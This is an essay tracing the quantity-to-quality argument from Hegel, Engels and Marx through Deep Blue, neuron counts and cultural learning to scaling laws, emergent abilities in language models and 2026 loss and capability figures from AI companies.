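AI companies spend much of their money on more chips, more data and longer training runs. According to the quantity-to-quality argument, enough of these will produce a new kind of ability. People who argue this way often rely on the general principle that a large enough change in amount becomes a change in kind. Both the principle and the doubts about it are much older than computers.

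### Hegel's measure and Engels's law

The German philosopher Hegel, in *Science of Logic* (1812–1816), held that everything has a *measure*, an amount that belongs to its nature. The amount can change within a certain range while the thing stays what it is, but past some point the thing becomes something else. He called a series of such points along one scale a nodal line. Burbidge (1997), in *On rupture, closure and dialectic*, quotes one of Hegel's examples, in which cooling water does not harden little by little. Hegel described such a transition as a leap, and thought that calling a change gradual does not explain it.

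He also used two ancient puzzles. Pulling one hair from a man's head doesn't make him bald, and taking one grain from a heap doesn't stop it being a heap, yet anyone who keeps going ends up with a bald man and no heap. Unlike water, which freezes at a definite temperature under ordinary conditions, a man doesn't become bald with the loss of any particular hair. A change of quality can therefore be real without a sharp threshold.

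McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, judged Hegel's whole treatment of measure invalid, arguing that Hegel had not justified his starting concept. This is an objection to deriving the principle from pure logic, and it leaves open whether nature contains examples of it.

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, turned the principle into a law of nature. In *Dialectics of Nature*, he wrote that qualitative changes "can only occur by the quantitative addition or subtraction of matter or motion", where "motion" means energy. If this is true, there is no new quality without a change in quantity. The argument about machines depends on the converse, that enough change in quantity brings a new quality. That doesn't follow, just as needing flour to bake a cake doesn't mean that enough flour will make one.

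Engels's *Anti-Dühring* (1877), a polemic against the philosopher Eugen Dühring, gave the example that people still use. At normal pressure water freezes at 0 °C and boils at 100 °C, so a steady change of temperature twice produces a sudden change of state. These temperatures vary with conditions. Water boils at about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest, and very pure water can stay liquid far below zero. Above about 374 °C and 220 atmospheres, liquid and gas are no longer distinct, so an engineer can take water around that point and turn it from one into the other without boiling it. Whether the change is sudden therefore depends on how temperature and pressure vary along the way, as well as on the amount of heat.

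Another of Engels's examples is a series of acids, each with one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the last. He listed their boiling points as 100, 118, 140, 162 and 175 °C and called each acid a qualitatively different body. They are different substances, but their boiling points rise fairly evenly. Engels also left out isomers, compounds that contain the same atoms in a different arrangement. Butyric acid, the fourth on his list, smells of rancid butter. Ethyl acetate has the same atoms, but it smells of nail varnish remover and boils at 77 °C. The difference in quality between these two comes from the arrangement of their atoms rather than the number.

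### Napoleon's cavalry

Engels took his last example from Napoleon, who compared the French cavalry, who rode badly but were well disciplined, to the Mamelukes of Egypt, who were superb riders but had no discipline. Two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, and 100 Mamelukes were equal to 100 Frenchmen. But 300 Frenchmen could generally beat 300 Mamelukes, and 1,000 Frenchmen always beat 1,500 Mamelukes.

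These figures show how much a Frenchman was worth, counted in Mamelukes, as the French force grew. He was worth less than two-thirds of a Mameluke in a group of three, exactly one in a group of 100, and more than one and a half in a group of 1,000. A smooth curve fits all of this. If *N* is the number of Frenchmen, one possibility is

$$v(N) = \left(\frac{N}{100}\right)^{0.2}$$

which makes each Frenchman worth about 0.5 in a group of three, 1.25 in a group of 300 and 1.6 in a group of 1,000. There is no leap anywhere on the curve. The only sudden change is in who wins, and it comes where the strength of one side overtakes that of the other.

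Engels explained that discipline works through closed order and planned manoeuvres, which need a minimum number of riders. Greater numbers helped the Mamelukes much less, since 1,500 of them lost to 1,000 French riders. So extra riders made a difference in kind only to an army that already had the organisation to use them.

Marx's own example was money, which becomes capital only above a sum that can be calculated from a few assumptions. If a labourer works eight hours a day to cover his own wages and four more for his employer, two labourers produce just enough surplus for the employer to live as well as one of them does. To live twice as well and reinvest as much as he spends on himself, the employer needs four times that surplus, or eight labourers.

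Dühring mocked Marx for deducing from a hazy Hegelian idea that a large enough sum turns into capital. Engels was indignant, because Marx had first worked out the minimum sum from facts about wages and hours, and only then remarked that it was another case of Hegel's law that quantity turns into quality. Someone who concludes from this law that machines will surpass people is making the same kind of inference that Engels thought it absurd to attribute to Marx.

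### Deep Blue and the neurons of squid

The principle reached a wide audience in February 1996, when IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Charles Krauthammer reported in Time that Kasparov thought quantity had become quality, meaning that a machine that calculates fast enough and far enough ahead reaches another level.

In his essay about the game, Kasparov writes that he was shaken when Deep Blue gave up a pawn for no immediate return. Strong humans make that kind of move on judgment, and he thought no computer would make it. He sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. Later he learned that the machine, which could examine more than 100 million positions a second, had simply calculated every line until it won the pawn back six moves later.

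This is a real case of quantity turning into quality. A program that looks five moves ahead finds only a lost pawn, while one that looks six moves ahead finds that the pawn comes back. A gradual increase in speed therefore produces a sudden change in the move chosen. The threshold depends on the position, however, and in another position the gain might be twenty moves away. Kasparov exploited this for the rest of the match by avoiding giving Deep Blue anything concrete to calculate towards, and he found that it then played without a plan. He won the match but lost the rematch to an improved Deep Blue the following year.

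Krauthammer extended the remark from chess to biology. Neurons fire in lemmings and squid, he wrote, but in large enough numbers and a "fantastic enough array" they produce a thought. The word "array" adds organisation, which is not a quantity. Krauthammer also had no counterpart to the six moves. More calculation improves chess by finding more distant rewards, but he did not explain why more neurons should produce thought or say how many it would take. He also moved from playing well, which Deep Blue had shown, to being conscious, which is a different quality.

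### Kolmogorov and Ilyenkov

Engels's law was part of official Soviet philosophy, but this did not settle whether machines could think. In the early 1950s the authorities campaigned against cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. According to Nautilus, computer specialists had to avoid even the phrase "logical operations", since it might suggest that machines could think. The campaign faded later in the decade, and a more open debate followed. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* traces the assumptions of later Soviet AI research to the arguments of those years.

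In a 1961 lecture, *Automata and Life*, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov said he saw no limit in principle to a cybernetic account of life, including human consciousness. He argued that a system made of different materials, but with the same essential organisation as a thinking being, would itself be a thinking being. This argument depends on organisation, and Kolmogorov was wary of relying on quantity alone. He held that if a problem can be solved only by searching through an enormous number of cases, machines will never solve it, however far technology advances. For instance, a chain of 1,000 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰¹ outcomes, too many for a machine of any conceivable speed to try.

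His best-known philosophical opponent was Evald Ilyenkov, who, according to Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald*, tried to reinvent dialectics against the state doctrine. Ilyenkov argued that a brain doesn't think by itself. A person uses it to think, after growing up among other people and the things they have made. He concluded that an engineer who wanted an artificial mind equal to a human one would have to model the whole body of human culture, in which an individual is only a single cell.

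When Ilyenkov published this argument in the second half of the 1960s, it looked like a reason to give up. Since then, engineers have trained language models on a large part of humanity's written culture, which is closer to what Ilyenkov said was needed than to modelling one brain. He would probably have objected that text only records culture, and that people acquire their minds by living and working in it. But he seems to have been right that copying a single brain was the wrong approach.

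### Three versions with a mechanism

Turing's comparison of a mind with an atomic pile is more precise than the general law. Suppose that each neutron, or each idea, gives rise on average to *k* new ones. One neutron then leads to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

as long as *k* is less than 1. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Size matters in a pile because neutrons arise throughout its volume but escape only through its surface, and a larger pile has less surface for its volume.

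Unlike the law alone, this account identifies the quantity, places the threshold at *k* = 1 and predicts warning signs before it. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago measured the neutrons as they added layers to the first nuclear reactor, and used those measurements to predict roughly how many layers it would need. Nobody has measured *k* for minds, which would be the number of worthwhile ideas that one idea produces in a person or a machine. Ideas that lead nowhere can't count towards it.

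The mathematician John von Neumann proposed another threshold in a lecture in 1948. Everyday experience suggests that a machine can build only things simpler than itself, as a machine tool does. Von Neumann argued that this is true only below a certain level of complexity. Above it, machines can build copies of themselves, or even machines more complex than themselves. He described a machine *D* with three parts: a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates the description, and a controller that runs both and puts the copy into the finished product. If φ(*X*) is the description of *X*, then *D* with its own description produces another *D* with the same description. With a description that includes some extra component *F*, it does more:

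$$D + \phi(D + F) \;\rightarrow\; (D + F) + \phi(D + F)$$

The product is more complex than its builder and can also reproduce. The threshold depends on whether the machine can both follow a description and copy it, not on the number of parts alone. A heap of a million gears remains below it. Biologists later found that cells do both with DNA. But someone or something still has to come up with *F*. Random changes to the description would mostly break the machine, just as most large mutations harm an animal. A more complex machine also isn't necessarily more intelligent.

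The physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) is the version of this principle that scientists quote most. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the laws of elementary particles, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the universe from them. One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid of four atoms that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average it points neither way. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws, but it is too large to flip and stays left-handed or right-handed. Similarly, a handful of water molecules has no exact freezing point, and water freezes at a sharp temperature only when there are very many molecules.

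In Anderson's account, the new quality is that a large system can settle into one of several states that are equivalent under the underlying laws. He ended by quoting Marx on quantitative differences becoming qualitative ones, followed by an exchange in which Fitzgerald says that the rich are different and Hemingway replies that they have more money.

Anderson's thesis, which some people cite in support of machine intelligence, also makes forecasting harder. If new laws appear at each level of size, and nobody can work them out from the level below, the behaviour of today's systems is a poor guide to what much larger ones will do. The larger systems could be far more intelligent, or different in some way that nobody wanted.

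### Counting neurons

Krauthammer's claim about neurons became easier to test when the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a quick way to count them. She and her colleagues dissolve a brain into a soup of cell nuclei, stain those that come from neurons and count a sample. The figures for chimpanzees are estimates based on data from other primates.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
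|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 0.09 kg | 6 billion | 1.7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

In primates, the number of neurons is proportional to the weight of the brain. A typical primate brain as heavy as ours would have about 93 billion neurons, so the human figure of 86 billion is not unusual. Herculano-Houzel concludes that ours is a scaled-up primate brain. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kg to have as many neurons as a person.

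This is the best biological evidence for the quantity-to-quality argument. Evolution seems to have produced human intelligence mainly by making more of what monkeys already had. But the elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Humans rank first only if we count just the neurons in the cortex, and they may not rank first even then. In 2014 researchers using another method estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with roughly 20 billion for humans by similar methods.

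A defender can reply that whales lack hands, or that their neurons are less densely packed and exchange signals more slowly. Both points are reasonable, but they add conditions to the theory after the neuron counts were known. If elephants had built cities, people would now cite their 257 billion neurons as the explanation.

### What separates people from chimpanzees

A person has less than three times as many neurons in the cortex as a chimpanzee, but people have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. Krauthammer would attribute the difference to a threshold somewhere between 6 and 16 billion neurons. Many anthropologists and psychologists attribute it instead to how well people learn from one another, which lets knowledge accumulate over generations.

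In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees with 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children who could not yet read and had not been to school. On tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden objects, judging amounts and using a stick to get a reward, both groups got about 68 percent right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children scored about 74 percent and the chimpanzees about half that. If human brains were more powerful all round, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. But children's brains are still growing at that age, and adults would do far better on the physical tasks, so the result shows which abilities develop first rather than how large the final gap is.

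The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives examples of how little individuals achieve by brainpower alone. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and died, although the local Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably. Like the Yandruwandha, the explorers ate a plant called nardoo, but apparently without all the steps that make it safe. They had as many neurons as anyone else but lacked a recipe that generations of other people had worked out.

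A simple model shows how much copying matters. If each generation invents *n* new skills and loses a fraction *l* of those it inherited, the number of skills *S* settles at the level where gains and losses balance:

$$S = \frac{n}{l}$$

If two groups each invent one skill per generation, a group that loses half of its skills each generation ends up with two, while a group that loses one in a hundred ends up with a hundred. The second group can do far more because it passes on its skills more accurately, though its members are no more inventive.

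Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes raised among people don't develop human intelligence. Kanzi, a bonobo who lived among researchers from infancy, learned to use a few hundred symbols and to follow many spoken requests, but went little further. Perhaps language and accurate copying required a larger brain, and culture then produced the rest of human intelligence. That would still be a case of quantity leading to quality, but the extra neurons would only have started the process.

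This weakens the comparison with chimpanzees as a basis for predictions about machines. If accumulated knowledge accounts for most of the distance from nut-cracking to physics, tripling the brain again might bring much less than the first tripling did, though many people expect it to lead to something equally far beyond us. Machines, however, can copy whatever one of them has learned without loss, which in the model makes *l* zero and lets *S* grow without limit.

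### Leaps, practice and bald men

Chinese philosophers, many of whom know Hegel and Marx well, have used these ideas directly in the debate on AI. Optimists in China argue much as optimists elsewhere do. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that in 2015 the computer scientist Huang Tiejun saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain". He cited growing data, hardware better than neurons, and machines' ability to run without rest and cooperate in any number. He expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans.

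Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, argues that AI develops through ruptures rather than by steady progress from narrow AI through general intelligence to superintelligence. Supporters of the steady-progress view describe a ladder to general intelligence, with rungs that include the programmable computer, machine learning and deep learning. Yang instead compares AI's development to bubbles bursting in boiling water, or to a rock with cracks that have not yet broken it apart, and identifies three ruptures. In the technological rupture, AI changes from a tool to an agent that acts by itself. In the philosophical one, a machine becomes a subject that knows things, with knowledge that doesn't depend on a human body. Yang calls the ontological rupture a "leap of being", after Kierkegaard's leap of faith, because people might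 have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God, whereas they trust a tool only conditionally.

Yang presents the paper as philosophical speculation and doesn't try to prove that superintelligence is possible. The ruptures mostly concern the role machines have in relation to people, which can change abruptly even while the machines' abilities grow smoothly. A teenager, for example, legally becomes an adult in a day, though their abilities develop over years. So Yang's ruptures would not stop engineers from reaching superintelligence by extending today's methods. They are a better argument against assuming that rules for tools will still work for agents.

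*Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (Yuan, 2021) also starts from Marx but concludes that AI cannot surpass people overall, because it is "machine 2.0", a product of human practice. Historical materialists hold that practice, the deliberate remaking of the world, is what makes people human. Marx wrote that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, first builds the structure in his mind. Yuan argues that AI has no purposes, creates nothing beyond what its algorithm allows and doesn't know what it is doing, as AlphaGo did not know that it was playing Go. Yuan adds that whether AI serves people or harms them depends on who owns it.

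Yuan in effect argues that the relevant difference is qualitative from the start and that no amount of computation can remove it. That may be true if the quality is self-awareness. But to conclude that AI can't surpass people, Yuan must also assume that a system without practice will perform worse, and supports this mainly by claiming that algorithms can't invent. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that claim. Yuan's point about ownership could be right even if the assumption about practice is wrong.

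Wang and Ma (2023) argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that general AI is impossible but super AI is not. General AI would be intelligence like ours, so to know that someone had built it, people would have to compare it with human intelligence and tell the two apart. Wang and Ma think there is no principled way to do so. They imagine a virus that kills humans but spares dogs, so that surgeons save people by moving their brains into dogs' bodies. The differences people knew of between humans and dogs would then no longer distinguish them, which Wang and Ma take to show that such differences are never necessary. They argue that the boundary between human and machine intelligence is vague in the same way, so the goal of general AI has no clear meaning and nobody can achieve it. Super AI avoids this problem because it would be far from the boundary, just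 as people can recognise a bald man without knowing exactly how few hairs make someone bald.

The comparison works against their first claim. A man who goes from a full head of hair to none must pass through the vague region in between, even though it has no exact boundary. Similarly, a machine that improves from far below people to far above them must pass through roughly human ability, unless its ability jumps past that level.

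There is a sensible idea close to theirs, though. Machines pass people in different domains at different times. By the time a machine catches up in its weakest domain, it may be far ahead in most of the others, so it may never be simply equal to a person. Human-level AI, in the sense of matching or exceeding people, would still be possible, but it might look superhuman from the start.

### When an appeal to quantity is an argument

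Hegel warned that a state or a fortune can grow until its size ruins it, though the growth at first looks like good luck. Passing the critical point in Turing's atomic pile can likewise give a power station or an explosion, depending on what else the engineers have built. So even someone who knows that a new quality is coming still has to show that it will be intelligence.

An appeal to quantity becomes a real argument when its author says beforehand what is growing, what ability should result, and why more of the first produces the second. The author should also have some way to locate the threshold, or at least to tell that it is getting closer. Fermi could do all of this. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted that a deeper search would find sacrifices that bring an advantage later, but not when the machine would beat Kasparov. Krauthammer's sentence about squid doesn't explain why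 a greater quantity would produce the new ability or how much would be needed.

Anyone making this argument also has to show that machines lack nothing except quantity. More riders helped the French because the riders were disciplined, and more computation will help a machine only if its design and training can make use of it. The claim that "enough computation will make machines better than people at everything" cannot be refuted as it stands, because "enough" can always mean more than anyone has tried. A claim that ten times as much computation will cut a particular kind of error by a given amount is more modest, but an experiment can refute it. Language models are unusually good subjects for such experiments because engineers know how large each one is and how much computation it took to train.

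## What increasing the size of neural networks has shown

In 2020, a team at OpenAI that included the physicist Jared Kaplan trained language models of many sizes and found that their errors fell along smooth curves as the models, the training text and the computation grew. Researchers call such a curve a *scaling law*. Engineers can use it to forecast how well a larger model will predict text before training it, somewhat as Fermi used neutron counts to forecast when his reactor would sustain a chain reaction.

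### What a scaling law predicts

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be about 0.69 if the model always gave that token a probability of 0.5, and zero if it always gave it a probability of 1.

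In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant is their estimate of the loss that would remain for a model of any size, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exact values are now mainly of historical interest. They depend on the text and the tokens, and when researchers at Epoch AI refitted some of the same results in 2024, they got a constant of about 1.82.

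Hoffmann's team used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters, the middle term shrinks to 0.038 and the loss to 1.89. With ten times as much text as well, the last term shrinks to 0.086 and the loss to 1.81. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computation, since computation is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*.

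These small differences in loss correspond to larger differences in *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and in this example it falls from 6.9 to 6.1. A larger model is not always better. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and took about as much computation to train, but it learned from only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a higher loss, 1.99, and Chinchilla beat it on most tests.

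The formula predicts only the loss, which is an average over all tokens, so an important ability such as arithmetic, chess or proving theorems may have little effect on it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation. If a model raises the probability it gives those answers from one in a thousand to almost one, its loss falls by only 0.0007. Scaling laws therefore support a precise claim about how quantity improves text prediction, but a conclusion about intelligence needs a separate argument.

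### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues defined an *emergent ability* as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell give the example of adding three-digit numbers in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

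Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is

$$p^{10}$$

When *p*, the model's chance of getting each token right, is 0.5, it gets about 0.1 percent of ten-token answers right. At 0.9 it gets 35 percent, and at 0.99 it gets 90 percent. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly when a researcher looks only at complete answers, even though accuracy on individual tokens improves steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size and the test records only whether the score has passed a threshold. Napoleon's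 cavalry followed the same pattern if its strength grew smoothly while the winner changed suddenly.

This objection is mostly about whether the jumps are predictable. The jump in usefulness can still be real, because people often need the whole answer to be right, as with a proof, which a single false step invalidates. But someone who had measured the probability of each token could have predicted the ability, provided they had thought to test for it. That condition matters because nobody has a list of the abilities that larger models will have.

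### Jumps during training

Scoring doesn't explain every case. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous measures and in networks' internal representations.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small language models whose makers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each starting from different random parameters. In one task, the model was shown the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and had to predict the next number, 9. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low for part of the training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the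 next. This rise came at a different time in each run, and in some runs of the smaller models it never came. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

Baherwani and colleagues also found a change in the network's attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Before the jump, the important heads gave nearly equal weight to all the earlier tokens. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy, and the task needed both kinds. When the researchers took the copy of the network saved just before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns they would have after it, the network gained most of the ability.

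In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on an artificial task with 16 binary digits, where each digit of the answer depended on three of the input digits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell sharply, each time because the network had found the right three digits for one part of the answer. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right digits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

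These jumps are compatible with a smooth scaling law, because a large model learns many things at different times, and its average error can fall steadily even if it learns each one suddenly. The jumps also help explain what size contributes. More parameters make training more likely to find a useful arrangement, and to find it early, but the ability comes from the arrangement. A different network design may find that arrangement more easily, and in one of the artificial tasks another kind of network learned the pattern far better than the kind used in language models. However, the Pythia models were tiny and the tasks very simple, so the abilities that matter most in today's systems may develop differently.

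*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous statistics such as word length and vocabulary, and found similar abrupt changes in several of them at once. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some discontinuities might be genuine.

### What complexity science counts as emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think this dispute has wrongly focused on suddenness. In complexity science, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description of the system that still predicts what it will do. Engineers, for example, can describe flowing water by its mass, pressure and a few other quantities without tracking individual molecules. A property can be emergent in this sense without appearing suddenly. Nor is a sudden change enough to show emergence, since a half-written program may do nothing until the programmer adds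 the last loop, and nobody would call the finished program emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence and expect a real case to show at least some of them. The parts may reorganise as their number grows, or the system may go through a sharp transition like freezing, provided that a simpler description fits the result. The system may also compress what it knows into an internal model and use that model, or discover a small set of building blocks for representing many different things. Finally, what it learns on one task may help it with different ones. Test scores alone can't establish most of these signs, so researchers have to look inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of legal moves, yet formed an internal representation of the board. This looked like a compact model of the game until another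 study suggested that it was a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

The Pythia experiments partly meet this standard because they trace a new ability to an understandable reorganisation inside the network. Nobody has comparable evidence for the abilities that matter most, such as finding proofs.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they think consists of doing "more with less". A mathematician explains many facts with a few ideas, while a collection of calculators needs a new device for each kind of problem. They saw little reason to expect this kind of intelligence from language models, though they thought the models would exceed us in many capabilities. The results of 2026 give some support to both the doubt and the prediction. Claude's explanation of its proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 250,000 pages, which is far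 from doing more with less. But Claude also solved several problems that nobody had solved before, and a collection of memorised tricks should fail on such problems. If Krakauer and colleagues are right about what intelligence is, machines may outperform people without being intelligent.

### How much of the progress came from size

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They refer to each model after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and before any reinforcement learning. Two weeks later Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, set OpenAI's losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)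 reports these figures:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

(The losses are lower than Chinchilla's because OpenAI measures them on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text.)

GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger model, and it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The o1 and o3 models predicted text about as well as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. OpenAI had trained them by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training procedure makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The model learns to try different approaches and to go back when it makes a mistake. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude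 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. However, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement, but it doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, where the difference is largest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

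A new method often gives engineers something new to increase. In OpenAI's 2024 charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in the computation used for reasoning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in the computation used for reinforcement learning raised the score about half as much, so matching the full gain would take roughly a 10,000-fold increase. With teams of agents, engineers can also increase the number of copies working on a problem. About 60 copies of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, but they would have achieved little if they had been unable to divide up the work and check one another. Tools can help without making the model larger. A proof checker, for example, lets a model find out which of its steps are wrong.

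Better methods also reduce how much computation each run needs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less. GPT-6 Astra took nearly ten times that limit. Yet Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was among the strongest models available, which suggests that computation in the final training run does not determine ability on its own. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, and thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He adds that computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's smaller training runs therefore partly depended on a large amount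 of computation used elsewhere.

In 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computation, and less to AI doing some of the research. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research while making its models larger. On either account, models grew and methods improved at the same time, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

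The claim that quantity alone turns into quality therefore poorly describes how AI advanced between 2023 and 2026. But the new methods also depended on earlier growth in network size. Pachocki recalls that GPT-4 used written reasoning well, which led researchers to train models specifically for it. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed, and a much weaker model might never have done so on hard problems.

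### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki argues that companies should use perplexity as a common measure of progress. One attraction is that ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the maximum. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9 percent and GPT-4 86.4 percent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93 percent are impossible without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

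Pachocki lists the abilities that appeared at different levels of loss. At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing, and at about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

This quantity-to-quality argument is more precise than Engels's or Krauthammer's because it has a measured quantity and a range in which something new should appear, but it still doesn't specify the new ability. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki found the earlier thresholds by looking back, and a forecast of "transformative capabilities" is hard to refute when almost any impressive result could count. Mowshowitz adds that many things improve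 over time, so the arrival of mathematical ability at a lower loss doesn't prove that the lower loss caused it.

Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity has several weaknesses. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses the gains from reasoning, and companies measure it on different data. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's data and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's, but these figures don't show which model predicts text better. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data, where it had a loss of 0.819.

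Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If it were 0.6 on OpenAI's data, GPT-3.5 would have been 0.39 above it and GPT-6.2 Astra only 0.16. A drop of 0.03 would then remove about a fifth of Astra's avoidable loss, compared with a thirteenth of GPT-3.5's. Pachocki expects small improvements near the lowest possible loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

He wanted companies to use the measure to set agreed limits on development, an idea that Altman and Brockman soon took up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most relevant is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

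A company could also easily manipulate its loss. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could change the last stage of pretraining to raise the loss without harming the finished product. Making a capability score look worse would require selling a worse product or lying about it.

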